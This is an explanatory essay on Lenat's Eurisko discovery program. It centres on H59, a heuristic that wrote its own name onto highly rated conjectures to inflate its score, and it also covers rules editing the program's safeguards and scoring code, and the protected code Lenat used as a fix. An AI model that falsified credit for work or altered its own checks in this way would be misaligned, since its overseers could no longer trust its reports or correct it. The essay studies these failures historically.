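# Self-crediting and parasitic heuristics in Eurisko, and their reading as early specification gaming

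## How Eurisko rated and rewrote its own rules

H59 was a rule in Eurisko, a program that searched for new ideas and for new rules to guide its own search. Whenever Eurisko produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its rating almost to the highest in the system. People still cite it as an early case of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended result.

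Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 and worked on it into the early 1980s. The program relied mainly on heuristics, rules of thumb that each specify when they apply and what actions to take. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported that he had tried the program in eight fields, including number theory, Lisp programming, the design of three-dimensional microchips and the design of fleets for a science-fiction war game. In two of the eight, the program worked on improving itself, looking for better heuristics in one and better ways of storing its own knowledge in the other.

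### From AM to Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. The journalist Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to create a broader version of any concept that had few examples. Using rules like these, AM progressed from sets to natural numbers, then to arithmetic and prime numbers.

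Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that some of AM's heuristics steered its search while others scored the results for usefulness and interest. AM could add and change concepts but not heuristics. By Johnson's account, the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10% after about 200 discoveries, and AM began defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that the heuristics, which he had written for sets, gave poor guidance once the program had moved on to numbers. He added a few new ones by hand, and that share rose slightly.

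The remedy was to let the program make its own heuristics. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) states the assumption behind Eurisko, that discovering useful heuristics is much the same kind of task as discovering useful mathematical concepts, so a program like AM could do it if it worked on heuristics as well as sets and numbers.

For several years this failed. Each heuristic then consisted of two large blocks of Lisp code, an IF part and a THEN part, some more than a page long, and random changes to a page of code almost always break it. Lenat gradually split the blocks into many small fields, each with one narrow job, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then often produced a rule that made sense. The split also made H59 possible, because a program that can usefully edit its rules in small pieces can also produce a rule that edits other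 records.

### Units, slots and two kinds of Worth

Eurisko stored everything it knew in units. A unit is the record that stands for one concept or one rule, and a slot is a named field in that record. Lenat printed one unit nearly in full, the one for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game. Some of its slots are these:

| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | The classes to which energy guns directly belong |
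| InitialWorth, Worth | 500, now 100 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyInitialWorth, MyWorth | 500, now 400 | How useful this unit has been to Eurisko |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | Of nine weapons examined in a recent run, one was an energy gun |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that first made the unit |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981, 16:19:46 | When Lenat typed it in |

The prefix "My" marks a fact about the unit as a piece of data in a program, while a slot without the prefix describes the thing itself. If the energy gun had included a slot called Creator, it would have held the name of the weapon's inventor.

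Both ratings run from 0 to 1000, and the energy gun's two scores fell for unrelated reasons. Its Worth dropped from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could cheaply carry enough armour to withstand energy guns. Nearly all ships soon had that armour, and the ships with energy guns kept losing. Its MyWorth dropped from 500 to 400 because the program had spent time trying to draw analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little result. According to Lenat, MyWorth reflects factors such as how compact the unit is, how little computing time it has wasted, how many interesting analogies the program has built from it, and how many changes to it have proved useful.

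For a heuristic, the two kinds of rating are nearly the same, because heuristics are for doing the program's own work. Lenat simply calls a heuristic's rating its Worth.

A unit's MyCreator slot holds the name of either the person who typed the unit in or the heuristic that first made it. According to Johnson, the war-game units all began with Lenat's name in this slot, and more and more of these slots held the names of heuristics as the program ran. Lenat kept such facts, though they took up memory, because other rules could look for patterns in them. A rule might compare all the units that one person had entered, or all the attempts by one new heuristic to find examples. The slot also made it easy to tell machine-made rules from Lenat's own.

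### The control loop

A run of Eurisko consisted of three nested loops, and each had the same three phases: select something, execute it, and hold a post-mortem.

The outermost loop chose a topic, such as Games, NumberTheory or DevicePhysics. Each topic had its own agenda, a ranked list of tasks, and the program stayed with one topic for minutes or, rarely, days of computing time. Lenat wanted it to keep working through dull stretches because he thought a researcher who drops each subject as soon as progress slows will make only superficial discoveries.

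The program then chose a task from that agenda, such as Lenat's example "Find some examples of prime palindromes." Each task had a list of reasons for doing it, and the program used these to recalculate the top task's rating before starting it. Reasons often became outdated while a task waited, and new ones seldom turned up, so the new rating was almost never higher than the old one. If it fell below the second task's rating, the program put the first task back on the list and tried again.

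The innermost loop chose and ran heuristics. The program collected those attached to the current concept or to any more general concept, which kept the number of candidates small. It tested their conditions, normally with a quick check for possible relevance before a slower check for actual relevance, and carried out the actions of those that passed. The loop ended when the rules had finished or the task had used up its allotted time and memory.

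Eurisko recorded its own performance in the post-mortems. After each rule, it recorded the time and space used and the new units created. After each task, it counted the rules that had succeeded and checked whether the task should go back on the agenda. A failed task usually went back along with new tasks that might help it succeed. The program stored these records in slots, like any other facts. For each concept in the war game, for instance, it created another unit, such as FocusOnEnergyGun, which represented the task of studying that concept and listed when the program had worked on it, for how long and with what result. Other heuristics could then draw conclusions from the list.

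### Where the ratings fed back

Credit assignment is how a program decides which of its parts to reward for a good result. Eurisko rewarded a part by raising its Worth, which affected what happened next in at least two ways.

One use of Worth was in choosing which rule to run. When several heuristics applied to a task and nothing else separated them, Eurisko preferred the more specific rule, the faster one, the one that bothered the user less, the one with the higher Worth and the older one. A rule with a Worth of 999 therefore did not automatically run first, but it did run somewhat more often than an otherwise equal rule with a lower rating, which gave it more chances to earn credit.

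A heuristic's survival was also linked to its Worth. Lenat describes a heuristic, R26, that proposed new concepts and used a great deal of computing time whenever it ran. Eurisko applied R26 to itself and produced a variant with one added condition, that there be plenty of time before the next task. The variant did better. Its Worth rose while the original's fell, and the program eventually archived the original. Eurisko also held very general problem-solving methods as rules it could run, but few ever produced anything useful, and their Worths were low.

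Neither of Lenat's two 1983 papers contains a formula for any of this. A programmer posting as White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the papers on the two programs "carefully avoided technical implementation details". H59's climb implies that a rule could gain Worth from the conjectures that listed it as a discoverer, but Lenat does not explain how much it gained, when, or whether several discoverers had to share the gain.

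### Rules that work on rules

Eurisko represented heuristics, like concepts, as units with slots, so any heuristic that could work on a concept could also work on a heuristic. Lenat deliberately did not separate ordinary rules from "meta-rules" that manage other rules. Eurisko later separated them on its own, mainly for aesthetic reasons, according to Lenat. It kept the distinction because it then found that running a rule on another rule usually took much longer than running it on an ordinary concept. The rules in the separate group could still run on both concepts and other rules.

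One sequence from Lenat's account shows the whole cycle:

1. A heuristic called H12 had run successfully many times. A second heuristic had the condition "an operator has been used many times successfully" and the action "try to generalise it". A heuristic counts as an operator, so the program put a task on the agenda: generalise H12.
2. When the task came up, a further heuristic found that H12's quick test of relevance joined its conditions with AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR in place of AND.
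3. H12′ passed its quick test far more often than H12 but turned out to be truly relevant no more often, and it saved no time. The program deleted it.
4. The program then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND by OR in the conditions of a heuristic, and another, much broader, forbade ever changing the main connective in a slot.
5. Most of these were bound to be too sweeping, so each had only a certain chance of taking effect while the program kept records of how it performed. The first of them, and a variant of another, became permanent.

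In Eurisko, heuristics or the program's own bookkeeping created, generalised, rated and deleted rules. Eurisko could rate and edit its heuristics in the same way as everything else, whereas AM's heuristics had scored its concepts but nothing had scored the heuristics.

Eurisko edited its own code as well as its rules, using units that represented the code's functions. Lenat had set out to give every function a unit, and by 1983 about half had one, as did every kind of slot, including MyCreator. After Eurisko found that Lisp's fast equality test, EQ, is a special case of the slower EQUAL, it went through its code swapping one for the other. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced bugs, and a few were improvements. Lenat also stored the control loop as units so that the program could revise it, but he reports that the revisions always ended in bugs.

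Russell Greiner, who built Eurisko's underlying language with Lenat and a third colleague, presented this openness as the main advance over AM. In *Overview of EURISKO*, an unsubmitted draft from 1981, he explains that the program's own components had the same form as facts about chips or numbers, and that the same editing functions worked on both. He adds that the user still made almost all the significant changes at that stage.

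The operation that wrote a value into a slot called for a justification of the new value. In Lenat's example, a figure deserved less trust if the program had worked it out under a tight time limit. He mentions no check on which rule wrote the value. By his account the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so a heuristic could alter the records of who had discovered what as easily as it could alter the specifications of an energy gun.

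### Overnight runs and morning reviews

Lenat left Eurisko running overnight on one or more Xerox 1100s, personal computers built to run Lisp, and reviewed the results each morning. He removed heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those that he "understood and liked". By the time he wrote his account, the war-game work alone had taken 1,300 hours of computing time, or about a hundred reviews at one every twelve hours or so.

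A heuristic's rating therefore came from both the program's own bookkeeping and Lenat's opinion, and the published accounts do not separate the two. He sometimes caught flaws in machine-made design rules that, by his estimate, would have taken the program "inordinate amounts of time" to correct unaided. He credited about 60% of the war game win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and he thought that neither could have won alone.

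## The rule that claimed credit and the rule that deleted rules

Lenat describes both rules in two short paragraphs about heuretics, his word for the study of heuristics. Heuretics was also the field in which Eurisko looked for better heuristics.

Eurisko made discoveries at three levels, from lowest to highest: concepts and conjectures in a field such as fleet design, heuristics for working in the field, and heuristics for finding heuristics. Lenat reports that strange "bugs" could arise at the upper two levels, and he gives an example of each. H59 claimed credit for other rules' conjectures, and the elimination rule called for the deletion of every machine-made heuristic.

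Lenat (1981) had already warned in *The Nature of Heuristics* that using a bad heuristic for a while is much more serious than pursuing a concept that leads nowhere. Each use of a heuristic can require the program to create and investigate many new concepts.

### H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, and its Worth quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat gives 999 in brackets, which could be either the rule's own score or the highest possible score. For comparison, the set-union operation had a Worth of 650 and the IsA slot had 600.

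Lenat writes that he examined H59 "quite excitedly" and could not understand at first why it was doing so well. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat does not print the rule, so its content has to be inferred from this behavior.

Such a rule could outscore the real discoverers. Suppose that ten heuristics each make three highly rated conjectures, that H59 adds its name to all thirty, and that the program gives every listed discoverer one point per conjecture. Each of the ten earns 3 points, and H59 earns 30. H59 would also have a cleaner record, because it attached itself only to conjectures that already had a high Worth, while a heuristic that really makes conjectures will make some bad ones.

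Eurisko routinely checked for other kinds of fault. It recorded how often the conjecture-proposing part of a heuristic had run and how often that part had ended in an error. It could also detect a rule whose quick relevance test took longer than its more thorough one, which Lenat says happened many times with machine-made rules. Adding a name to a list takes little time and seldom fails, so H59 would probably have passed both checks.

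Lenat does not explain why reading the rule did not reveal the trick. One possible reason is that Eurisko stored each heuristic as many small pieces of code in separate slots, which a reader had to put together. Another is that a discovery program has to record discoverers somehow, so an instruction to add a name to conjectures may have looked like ordinary bookkeeping until Lenat saw whose conjectures they were.

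H59's high rating probably came from the program's bookkeeping rather than Lenat's morning reviews. He rewarded heuristics that he understood, and he did not understand H59 even when its Worth was already near the maximum. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons write in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that in June 1981 he occasionally used these reviews to give an extra reward to an idea that Eurisko had undervalued. One morning he noticed that a tiny lifeboat had survived after the rest of its fleet was destroyed, because no enemy weapon could hit it. He made sure that the tournament fleet included a ship like it.

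Lenat does not say how H59 arose, how long it ran or whether he deleted it. He writes that it listed itself as "one of the discoverers", which implies that the real discoverers were still listed. He does not report that H59 invented conjectures or raised their ratings. It left the conjectures unchanged and falsified only the credit for finding them. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules could change any safeguard in Eurisko's code, and he eventually made a small part of the code impossible for them to change.

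### The elimination rule

Lenat describes the elimination rule even more briefly and gives it no number. It arose during what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by Eurisko. The rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Eurisko had made this rule too, so it applied to itself. It was among the first heuristics the program deleted, and Lenat writes that "the problem solved itself".

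Applying a rule to itself could also work well, as it did with R26. Lenat and colleagues describe another heuristic that recommended trying more specialised versions of any heuristic that was sometimes useful but sometimes only took up time. Applied to itself, it produced several new heuristics, at least one of them useful.

Lenat calls the early deletion of the elimination rule lucky, and a small calculation shows why. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from his paper. Suppose that Eurisko has 20 machine-made heuristics, including the elimination rule, that it deletes them in random order, and that the deletions stop as soon as the elimination rule is gone. The elimination rule is then equally likely to be in any position from 1st to 20th. If it comes 1st, no other heuristic is lost, and if it comes 20th, all 19 others are lost. The average loss is:

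(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) / 20 = 190 / 20 = 9.5

On average, then, the rule deletes half of the other machine-made heuristics before it deletes itself. The chance that it is among the first three deleted, so that Eurisko loses at most two others, is 3 in 20.

With more heuristics, an early deletion of the elimination rule would be luckier still. Lenat reports in a footnote to his earlier paper that Eurisko had made over 300 heuristics about heuristics by April 1981, but he does not say how many were still in use. With 300, the average loss would be 149.5 heuristics, and the elimination rule would have a 1% chance of being among the first three deleted.

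The calculation assumes that Eurisko deleted heuristics in random order and that the deletions stopped once the elimination rule was gone. Either assumption may be wrong. Eurisko ranked its tasks by the reasons for doing them, so the order was probably not random, and Lenat does not say what brought the elimination rule to the front. If the rule had already placed a separate deletion task on the agenda for each heuristic, those tasks would have remained after it was deleted. Eurisko did re-examine the reasons for a task before starting it, so a task whose only reason was a deleted rule might then have dropped down the agenda, but Lenat reports only that the problem ended.

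The heuristics at risk had taken a lot of computing time to produce. In mathematics, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and found 11 valuable new heuristics, along with other things. One came from number theory, where the program could multiply numbers quickly but was slow to find all the factorisations of a number. The resulting heuristic was that it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute an inverse function, even one needed only once. In the war game, the program found that the best value for a ship's design setting was usually close to an extreme but not at it. That heuristic remained useful in 1982, after the organisers had changed the tournament's rules.

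The low opinion of machine-made heuristics had some basis, since almost all of them had been useless for the project's first few years. But the elimination rule targeted heuristics only for being machine-made, regardless of how well they performed.

Eurisko normally removed a bad heuristic based on evidence about that particular heuristic. For example, it deleted H12′, the copy of H12 with OR in place of AND, only after finding that H12′ did no better than the original.

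Eurisko also turned the lesson from H12′ into new heuristics, which it tried out before making any of them permanent. One that became permanent was a variant of a rule against generalising any heuristic's quick relevance test. Lenat mentions no trial for the elimination rule, though it was much broader. If Eurisko had fully carried out the elimination rule while the heuristics made from the H12′ mistake were in place, it would have deleted them too, because they were machine-made. It could then have made the same mistake with another heuristic.

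Richard Forsyth gives a different version of the story in a 1984 book chapter, *The Expert Systems Phenomenon*, which appeared a year after Lenat's account and is quoted on Ralph Kenyon's website. In Forsyth's version, Eurisko found that human rules tended to be better than its own, so it made a rule to delete any machine-made rule. The first machine-made rule it erased was that one. Lenat mentions an experiment but no comparison with human rules. He also writes that the elimination rule was "one of the first" to go, so Eurisko may have deleted a few others before it. The passage Kenyon quotes gives no source for the changed details, and Lenat's version is more reliable because he ran the program.

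### Johnson's version of the credit-claiming rule

Johnson ends his 1984 article with a rule very like H59. He writes that the rule, in effect, "had learned how to cheat". During one run, Lenat noticed that the Worth of a newly discovered heuristic kept rising, which suggested a valuable find. But the heuristic did nothing useful. It searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots. Johnson had interviewed Lenat and also quotes from the 1983 paper, but he does not say which was the source of this story.

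The two accounts differ in several ways:

| | Lenat | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the rule | H59 | None given |
| When it appeared | Among the first heuristics that Eurisko made | During one run |
| What drew attention to it | A Worth near the maximum | A Worth that kept rising |
| What it claimed | New conjectures with a high Worth | The new concepts with the highest Worth |
| When it acted | Whenever Eurisko made such a conjecture | After a search through the pool of new concepts |
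| Where it put its name | Among the discoverers | In the MyCreator slot |
| What Lenat did about it | Put some code beyond the rules' reach | Not mentioned |

The most important difference is where the rule put its name. H59 could add itself to a list of discoverers without removing anyone. MyCreator records who or what first made a unit, which suggests that it holds only one name. If so, the rule in Johnson's account would have erased the real creator's name and might have taken all of that creator's credit. If the rule ever put its name on a unit that Lenat had typed in, the program could also have treated that unit as machine-made.

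It is unclear from the two texts whether Johnson was describing H59 loosely or a related rule. Both accounts include a rule with a very high Worth that did no useful work and wrote its name into the records of other rules' successes. But Lenat also writes of a "generic type" of trick that was hard to prevent, which could mean that he saw more than one form of it. Lenat's account is the better source for the details of H59, since he gives the rule's number and describes how he investigated it.

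A later version appears on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum. It compares some of Eurisko's heuristics to viruses and describes one that inserted its name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which would make the program use it more often. Eurisko treated heuristics as concepts, so this could be a narrower version of Johnson's account. The claim about extra use also fits Worth's role in choosing which rule to run, but neither Lenat nor Johnson reports that the rule ran more often.

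Johnson also describes a fault that Lenat's paper does not mention. He writes that a "mutant" heuristic sometimes appeared that did little more than trigger itself repeatedly, which put the program into an infinite loop.

To guard against loops, Eurisko recorded the average time and memory that each function used, and how much these varied. Lenat writes that the program could use these figures to detect when it was in danger of an infinite loop, even if nothing in the code made the loop obvious. A rule that kept triggering itself would therefore have shown up as a problem in these statistics, whereas the program's ratings made H59 look like a great success.

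Lenat also reports that Eurisko damaged itself while working on Lisp. Once the program had worked out the concept of atoms, the basic indivisible items of the language, it could destroy the environment it was running in by overwriting data attached to atoms. Lenat writes that this was hard to prevent from then on. He does not suggest that any rule gained Worth from the damage, and Johnson does not report that the self-triggering heuristic gained any from its loop.

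## Lenat's view: a scoring bug, fixed with protected code

Lenat called H59 and the elimination rule "bugs" (the quotation marks are his). He described H59's trick as a kind of "finessing" of Eurisko's evaluation mechanism, meaning that the rule got credit without doing the work the evaluation was meant to reward. On this view, H59 itself worked correctly, carrying out its action whenever its condition held, and the mistake was in the scoring, which raised the Worth of every rule listed as a discoverer without checking that the rule had helped to make the conjecture. Johnson takes a similar view at first, introducing his version of the rule with the remark that every program has bugs to work out.

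This explanation needs few assumptions. H59 did not have to refer to its own rating, and Lenat gives no sign that it did. A condition about the Worth of new conjectures and an instruction to write one name would have produced everything he observed.

The explanation also suggests that Eurisko lacked a check on whether the rules credited with a conjecture had actually found it. The program already collected most of the information needed for this check. After each rule ran, it recorded which new units the rule had created. When a heuristic created a unit, the unit's MyTimeOfCreation slot had to point to the task in progress as well as the date. If the program kept similar records for conjectures, the scoring code could have looked up each name on a conjecture's list of discoverers and rewarded only the rules whose records included that conjecture.

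Eurisko checked only that the entries in a slot were of the right kind. The unit for the IsA slot, for example, specifies that each entry must be a unit representing a set. A similar condition on a list of discoverers would presumably have required the name of a person or a heuristic. H59 was a heuristic, so its name would have met that condition even though H59 had not made the discovery.

In fleet design, the program tested contributions by experiment, so a design rule could not pass just by having its name on a list. After each simulated battle, Lenat reports, the program proposed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winning design over the losing one. It then checked these rules against recorded battles. If more than one survived, it simulated more battles using new fleets that each followed one of the rules and broke the others.

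Even there, Eurisko sometimes drew the wrong conclusion. Energy guns failed because armour stopped them, but the program inferred that it was probably not worth having many weapons that could not hit at all at one range. Lenat thought this was a good rule, although it did not describe the main problem with energy guns. Such errors are common in credit assignment, and on Lenat's reading H59 was a more spectacular one.

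### A worked example

Lenat's 1983 paper contains no formula for updating Worth, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose every rule starts at a Worth of 500, the ceiling is 1000, and each strong conjecture adds 10 points to every rule listed as its discoverer. Ten ordinary rules each make 2 strong conjectures a night, so each rule gains 20 points. H59 makes none, but it adds its name to all 20 conjectures and gains 200 points.

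| Worth after | Ordinary rule | H59 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 |
| Night 1 | 520 | 700 |
| Night 2 | 540 | 900 |
| Night 3 | 560 | 1000 (ceiling) |

An ordinary rule would need 25 nights to reach the same score. Someone reviewing the program every morning would see H59 below the maximum score only twice.

A rule with a higher Worth also got to run more often. Eurisko limited the time and memory for each task, so rules late in the order might not run at all. Suppose a task has time for one more rule, and H59 and an older, ordinary rule differ only in age and Worth. On the first night both have a Worth of 500, so the program picks the older rule. From the second night H59 has 700 and the ordinary rule has 520, so the program picks H59.

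These extra turns do not raise H59's score in the example, because its name is already on every conjecture. But if the ordinary rule loses half its turns and makes only one strong conjecture a night, it needs 50 nights to reach the ceiling, and the program ends up with fewer conjectures.

Greiner describes a related tendency in an imaginary session showing how he expected Eurisko to behave. Under a general rule to stick with known winners, the program would follow more suggestions from any user, heuristic or task that had supplied a good idea. When a decision turned out badly, each rule that had led to it would receive a "demerit", which reduced its influence on later decisions. A rule like H59 would seldom receive one, since it made no decisions about what to try.

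The example also suggests that removing a rule and seeing what changes is a better way to measure its contribution. Removing one of the ordinary rules lowers the night's total from 20 strong conjectures to 18, while removing H59 leaves it at 20. But testing all eleven rules this way takes eleven extra nights, and removing a rule can also affect others that build on its results. Lenat does not report that Eurisko tested its heuristics this way.

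### Why an ordinary check was not enough

The obvious repair is a few lines of code that compare each list of discoverers with the record of which rule made what. Lenat rejected safeguards of this sort because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included the safeguards.

Such a check depends on the record, the code that compares the names with it, and the instruction that calls that code. A rule could write to the record, because Eurisko kept its records in slots. The rule could also edit the comparison code or remove the instruction.

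A very small edit could reverse part of Eurisko's behavior. Greiner gives the example of the part that chose the next task. To make it run the least interesting task first instead of the most interesting, someone would only have to find the right unit and change a "less than" sign to a "greater than" sign. The same kind of change could make a check that rewards real discoverers reward everyone else instead.

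Such an edit would also take effect without anyone reinstalling the program. Greiner explains that Eurisko's underlying language kept several versions of each piece of code, including a readable one for editing and a fast one for running. Changing the readable version invalidated the fast one, and the language produced a new fast version the next time the program needed it.

Eurisko made new rules mostly by changing old ones, so a rule that altered the scoring code could arise by accident. If the alteration disabled the check, the Worth of H59 or a similar rule would start to rise again, and Eurisko would count this as progress because it measured progress by Worth.

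This is an argument about what could happen. Lenat does not report that he installed a check and that a rule then disabled it.

The exposure followed from a design principle Lenat had set out earlier. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, he proposed that heuristics should monitor the program's stock of heuristics and call for new ones when the old ones became inadequate. The same interpreter could run these monitoring rules and all the others. He added that the top-level control loop could itself consist of heuristic rules, which he expected to change occasionally, though very slowly.

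The principle made the program very flexible, but it let the rules edit every part of the program. A heuristic that monitored other heuristics by their Worth would also have used a number that H59 had inflated.

### Damage from self-modification

Eurisko had a poor record of changing its own code even apart from H59. Bugs followed every revision of the control loop, and Lenat blames them on the program's "inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on". Eurisko succeeded in automatic programming only when it modified functions that Lenat had coded as units, where each piece of code was short and had a known purpose. He describes large programs as having thousands of pieces in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change is likely to cause an error.

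Some of the errors came from changes that looked like improvements. Lisp can join lists with APPEND, which copies the first list, or with NCONC, which alters it directly. NCONC is faster but can corrupt any other data that uses that list. Eurisko discovered that it could replace APPEND with NCONC, as it had with EQUAL and EQ. Lenat writes that both substitutes were fast but sometimes wrong, or even hazardous. The program then defined a class of fast but dangerous functions, which he thought a useful concept for Lisp programmers.

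Eurisko also tried to make functions more general by removing conditions joined by AND, which often caused errors. Lisp tests the conditions in an AND in order, so an early condition may protect a later one. For example, a function may check that something is a list before asking for its first item, and without that check the second condition can fail. Eurisko learned a heuristic from these errors, which was to remove conditions only where all the conditions in the AND could be tested at the same time.

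Eurisko discovered atoms, which let it damage the Lisp system it was running in, through a series of reasonable steps that began with comparing EQ and EQUAL. EQ tests whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL tests whether they have the same structure and contents. Eurisko defined the set of things that can be EQUAL without being EQ, and then the set of everything else, which turned out to be the atoms.

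Lenat and colleagues report another case in the caption to a drawing of a chip component. Eurisko had designed a device it classified as a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The device needed a column of material that was not in the design. A bug in the program's array bounds checking, the code that tests whether a position lies inside the grid, had caused it to treat the column as present. Eurisko had introduced the bug while "improving" its own code.

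Of these cases, the flip-flop is the closest to H59, because the damage was to a check and made a design look better than it was. Lenat and colleagues do not say whether any rule gained Worth from the device. But the case shows that Eurisko could break the code that evaluated its results even when no rule stood to gain Worth, which supports both Lenat's concern about safeguards and his habit of treating such episodes as bugs.

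### The protected meta-level

Lenat describes his solution in one sentence, saying that he and his colleagues "finally opted for" a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This meta-level, which is different from Eurisko's meta-rules, was presumably in place by October 1982, when the journal received his revised paper.

The solution went against his aim of giving every function a unit that the program could inspect and edit. In practice, the loss may have been small. If the protected code included the control loop, for example, Eurisko lost only the ability to make changes that had never worked.

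Lenat does not say what the protected code did, how large it was or how the system kept the rules out of it. He also does not say whether it covered the records of credit for discoveries, or whether he tested it by running H59 again.

The question about records matters most, because H59 had not changed the scoring code. It had written a false entry in a list that the scoring code read. The effect of the protection therefore depends on what it covered. In the worked example, there are at least three possibilities:

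1. **Only the code that adds points.** H59 still puts its name on 20 conjectures and gains 200 points a night.
2. **The code that adds points and a check against the records of which rule made what, but not the records themselves.** H59 gains nothing. A variant of H59 that also wrote false entries in those records would gain 200 points a night.
3. **The records as well, so that only protected code can write to them.** Neither H59 nor the variant gains anything.

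Lenat probably chose something closer to the second or third, since the first would not have stopped the rule he was describing, but his sentence is consistent with all three. Later research has examined more closely whether protected code is enough in general.

### Eurisko's other guards

Eurisko had other protections, most of which Lenat had designed to address other faults. The most detailed were its performance records. Lenat and colleagues print the unit for H65, a heuristic for simulating the movement of electric charge in a device. The part of H65 that did the computing had succeeded 12 times, averaging 72 seconds, and failed once, after 4 seconds. H65 as a whole also had 12 successes, averaging 89 seconds, and one failure. The unit had about a dozen more slots for such records.

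These records would have shown that a heuristic was slow or kept failing, but not whether its successes were worth anything. H59's records would probably have looked better than H65's.

Eurisko used its timing records to enforce some of its own assumptions. Lenat writes that each rule was supposed to take about a minute to run. The program could detect rules that broke such expectations, and the same records helped it identify infinite loops. For the war game, he added three heuristics by hand, H61, H62 and H63, to check whether a simulated battle had ended, predict its outcome and detect loops. The program could predict a winner if one side's advantage kept growing, or call a draw if the strengths of both sides stayed about the same for several rounds.

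The program also looked into units that used a lot of memory. Lenat and colleagues show a task to find out what a new device did. One reason for the task was that the device was "taking up a lot of room so let's see if it's a loser". A short rule like H59 would not have attracted attention this way.

Another protection was to put new rules on trial. Eurisko gave every heuristic it made in response to the failure of H12′ only some chance of taking effect. Lenat does not say whether H59 went through a trial, but the worked example suggests that a trial would have slowed it without exposing it. Suppose the program follows H59 a quarter of the time. H59 then adds its name to about 5 conjectures a night instead of 20, and gains about 50 points a night. It reaches the ceiling in about 10 nights with an excellent trial record, while an ordinary rule needs 25 nights.

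The last protection was Lenat himself, who could delete any rule in his morning review. Eurisko could help by explaining what a function was for, how long it usually took and why the program had called it. But his control was weaker during a run. When a user asked to change a concept, Eurisko put the request on its agenda as a very high-priority task, and a task with an even higher priority could go first. Eurisko dealt with interruptions quickly, but Lenat points out that this was only a courtesy defined by rules, not something he had built into the system.

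Lenat's review caught H59 after its high score drew his attention. If H59 had settled at a Worth of 700, among the useful rules, he would have had less reason to look. His review therefore depended on the trick being very successful.

### Whether the patch solved the problem

One patch does not show that Lenat had dealt with the whole class of failures, and he does not claim that he had. He writes that he chose protected code, but does not say how well it worked, how long Eurisko ran with it or whether any similar rule appeared afterwards.

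Lenat's wording suggests that the trick may have come back at least once before the patch. He says that it "turned out to be particularly difficult to prevent this generic type of finessing", and people usually learn that something is difficult to prevent by trying to prevent it. The word "finally" suggests that he had considered or tried other solutions first, and "generic type" suggests that the trick took more than one form. But he may simply have seen one rule, thought about possible safeguards and realised that they all had the same weakness.

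Self-crediting could be expected to recur whichever reading is right, because one of Eurisko's heuristics suggested generalising any operator that had often run successfully, and H59 would have qualified by the program's own records. A more general version might also have added its name to conjectures of middling Worth, or to new concepts, as in Johnson's story. Deleting H59 would not have removed any variant the program had already made from it.

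Even a long run without another case would have been weak evidence that the patch worked. Suppose that 1 in 300 new heuristics gets round the scoring and that the patch has no effect at all. The chance that the next 100 heuristics include no such rule is:

(299/300)^100 ≈ 0.72

So the program would probably have produced no new case even if the patch were useless. With a useless patch, the chance of seeing none would have fallen to 5% only after about 900 heuristics. The rate of 1 in 300 is only an illustration, based on Lenat's remark that Eurisko had made over 300 heuristics about heuristics by April 1981 and on the single rule of this kind that he describes. Putting H59 back into the patched program would have been a quicker and more informative test, though only of that one form of the trick.

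## The parasite view: free riders in a population of rules

Lenat traced H59's success to a fault in the scoring. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler treated Eurisko's rules as an evolving population and described what H59 did as parasitism. Their paper compares systems that improve by trying variations and weeding out failures, including biological ecosystems, markets, a computer tournament and Eurisko.

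In Miller and Drexler's reading, heuristics play the role in Eurisko that genes play in biology. Some heuristics make altered copies of others, and some rate others. Heuristics compete for high ratings because the ratings determine how much computing time each one gets. H59 won that competition without discovering anything. Miller and Drexler group it with the infinite loops that, they say, Lenat reported on long runs of the program. They see both as parasites, systems that use up resources and return nothing of value.

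Miller and Drexler's account of H59 differs slightly from Lenat's. They write that the rule listed itself as a creator of whatever *heuristics* the program rated as interesting, while Lenat writes that it listed itself as a discoverer of *conjectures*. The LessWrong wiki also describes a virus-like rule that posed as the creator of other heuristics, so its version may go back to Miller and Drexler rather than to Lenat.

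Lenat himself used evolutionary language, but he applied it to the things Eurisko's heuristics worked on. Miller and Drexler added the claim that the heuristics were evolving too. Lenat called the fleet-design work a "heuristically-guided evolution process", and one of Eurisko's eight fields was a simulation in which organisms competed and the fittest left mutated offspring. He reports that the simulated species hardly improved when mutations were random, but improved quickly once heuristics suggested which changes belonged together, such as thicker fur with whiter fur and smaller ears.

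### Selection without a motive

This view's main strength is that it explains H59's rise without assuming that any part of the program wanted a high rating. Miller and Drexler make the same point about human institutions. Profitable businesses and vote-winning politicians come to dominate their fields whatever the people involved feel, so an observer can predict a good deal by treating profit and votes as the motives. Selection likewise favours genes that are copied more, though genes have no minds. In Eurisko, a rule that received credit kept its place and got some extra chances to run, however it had got the credit.

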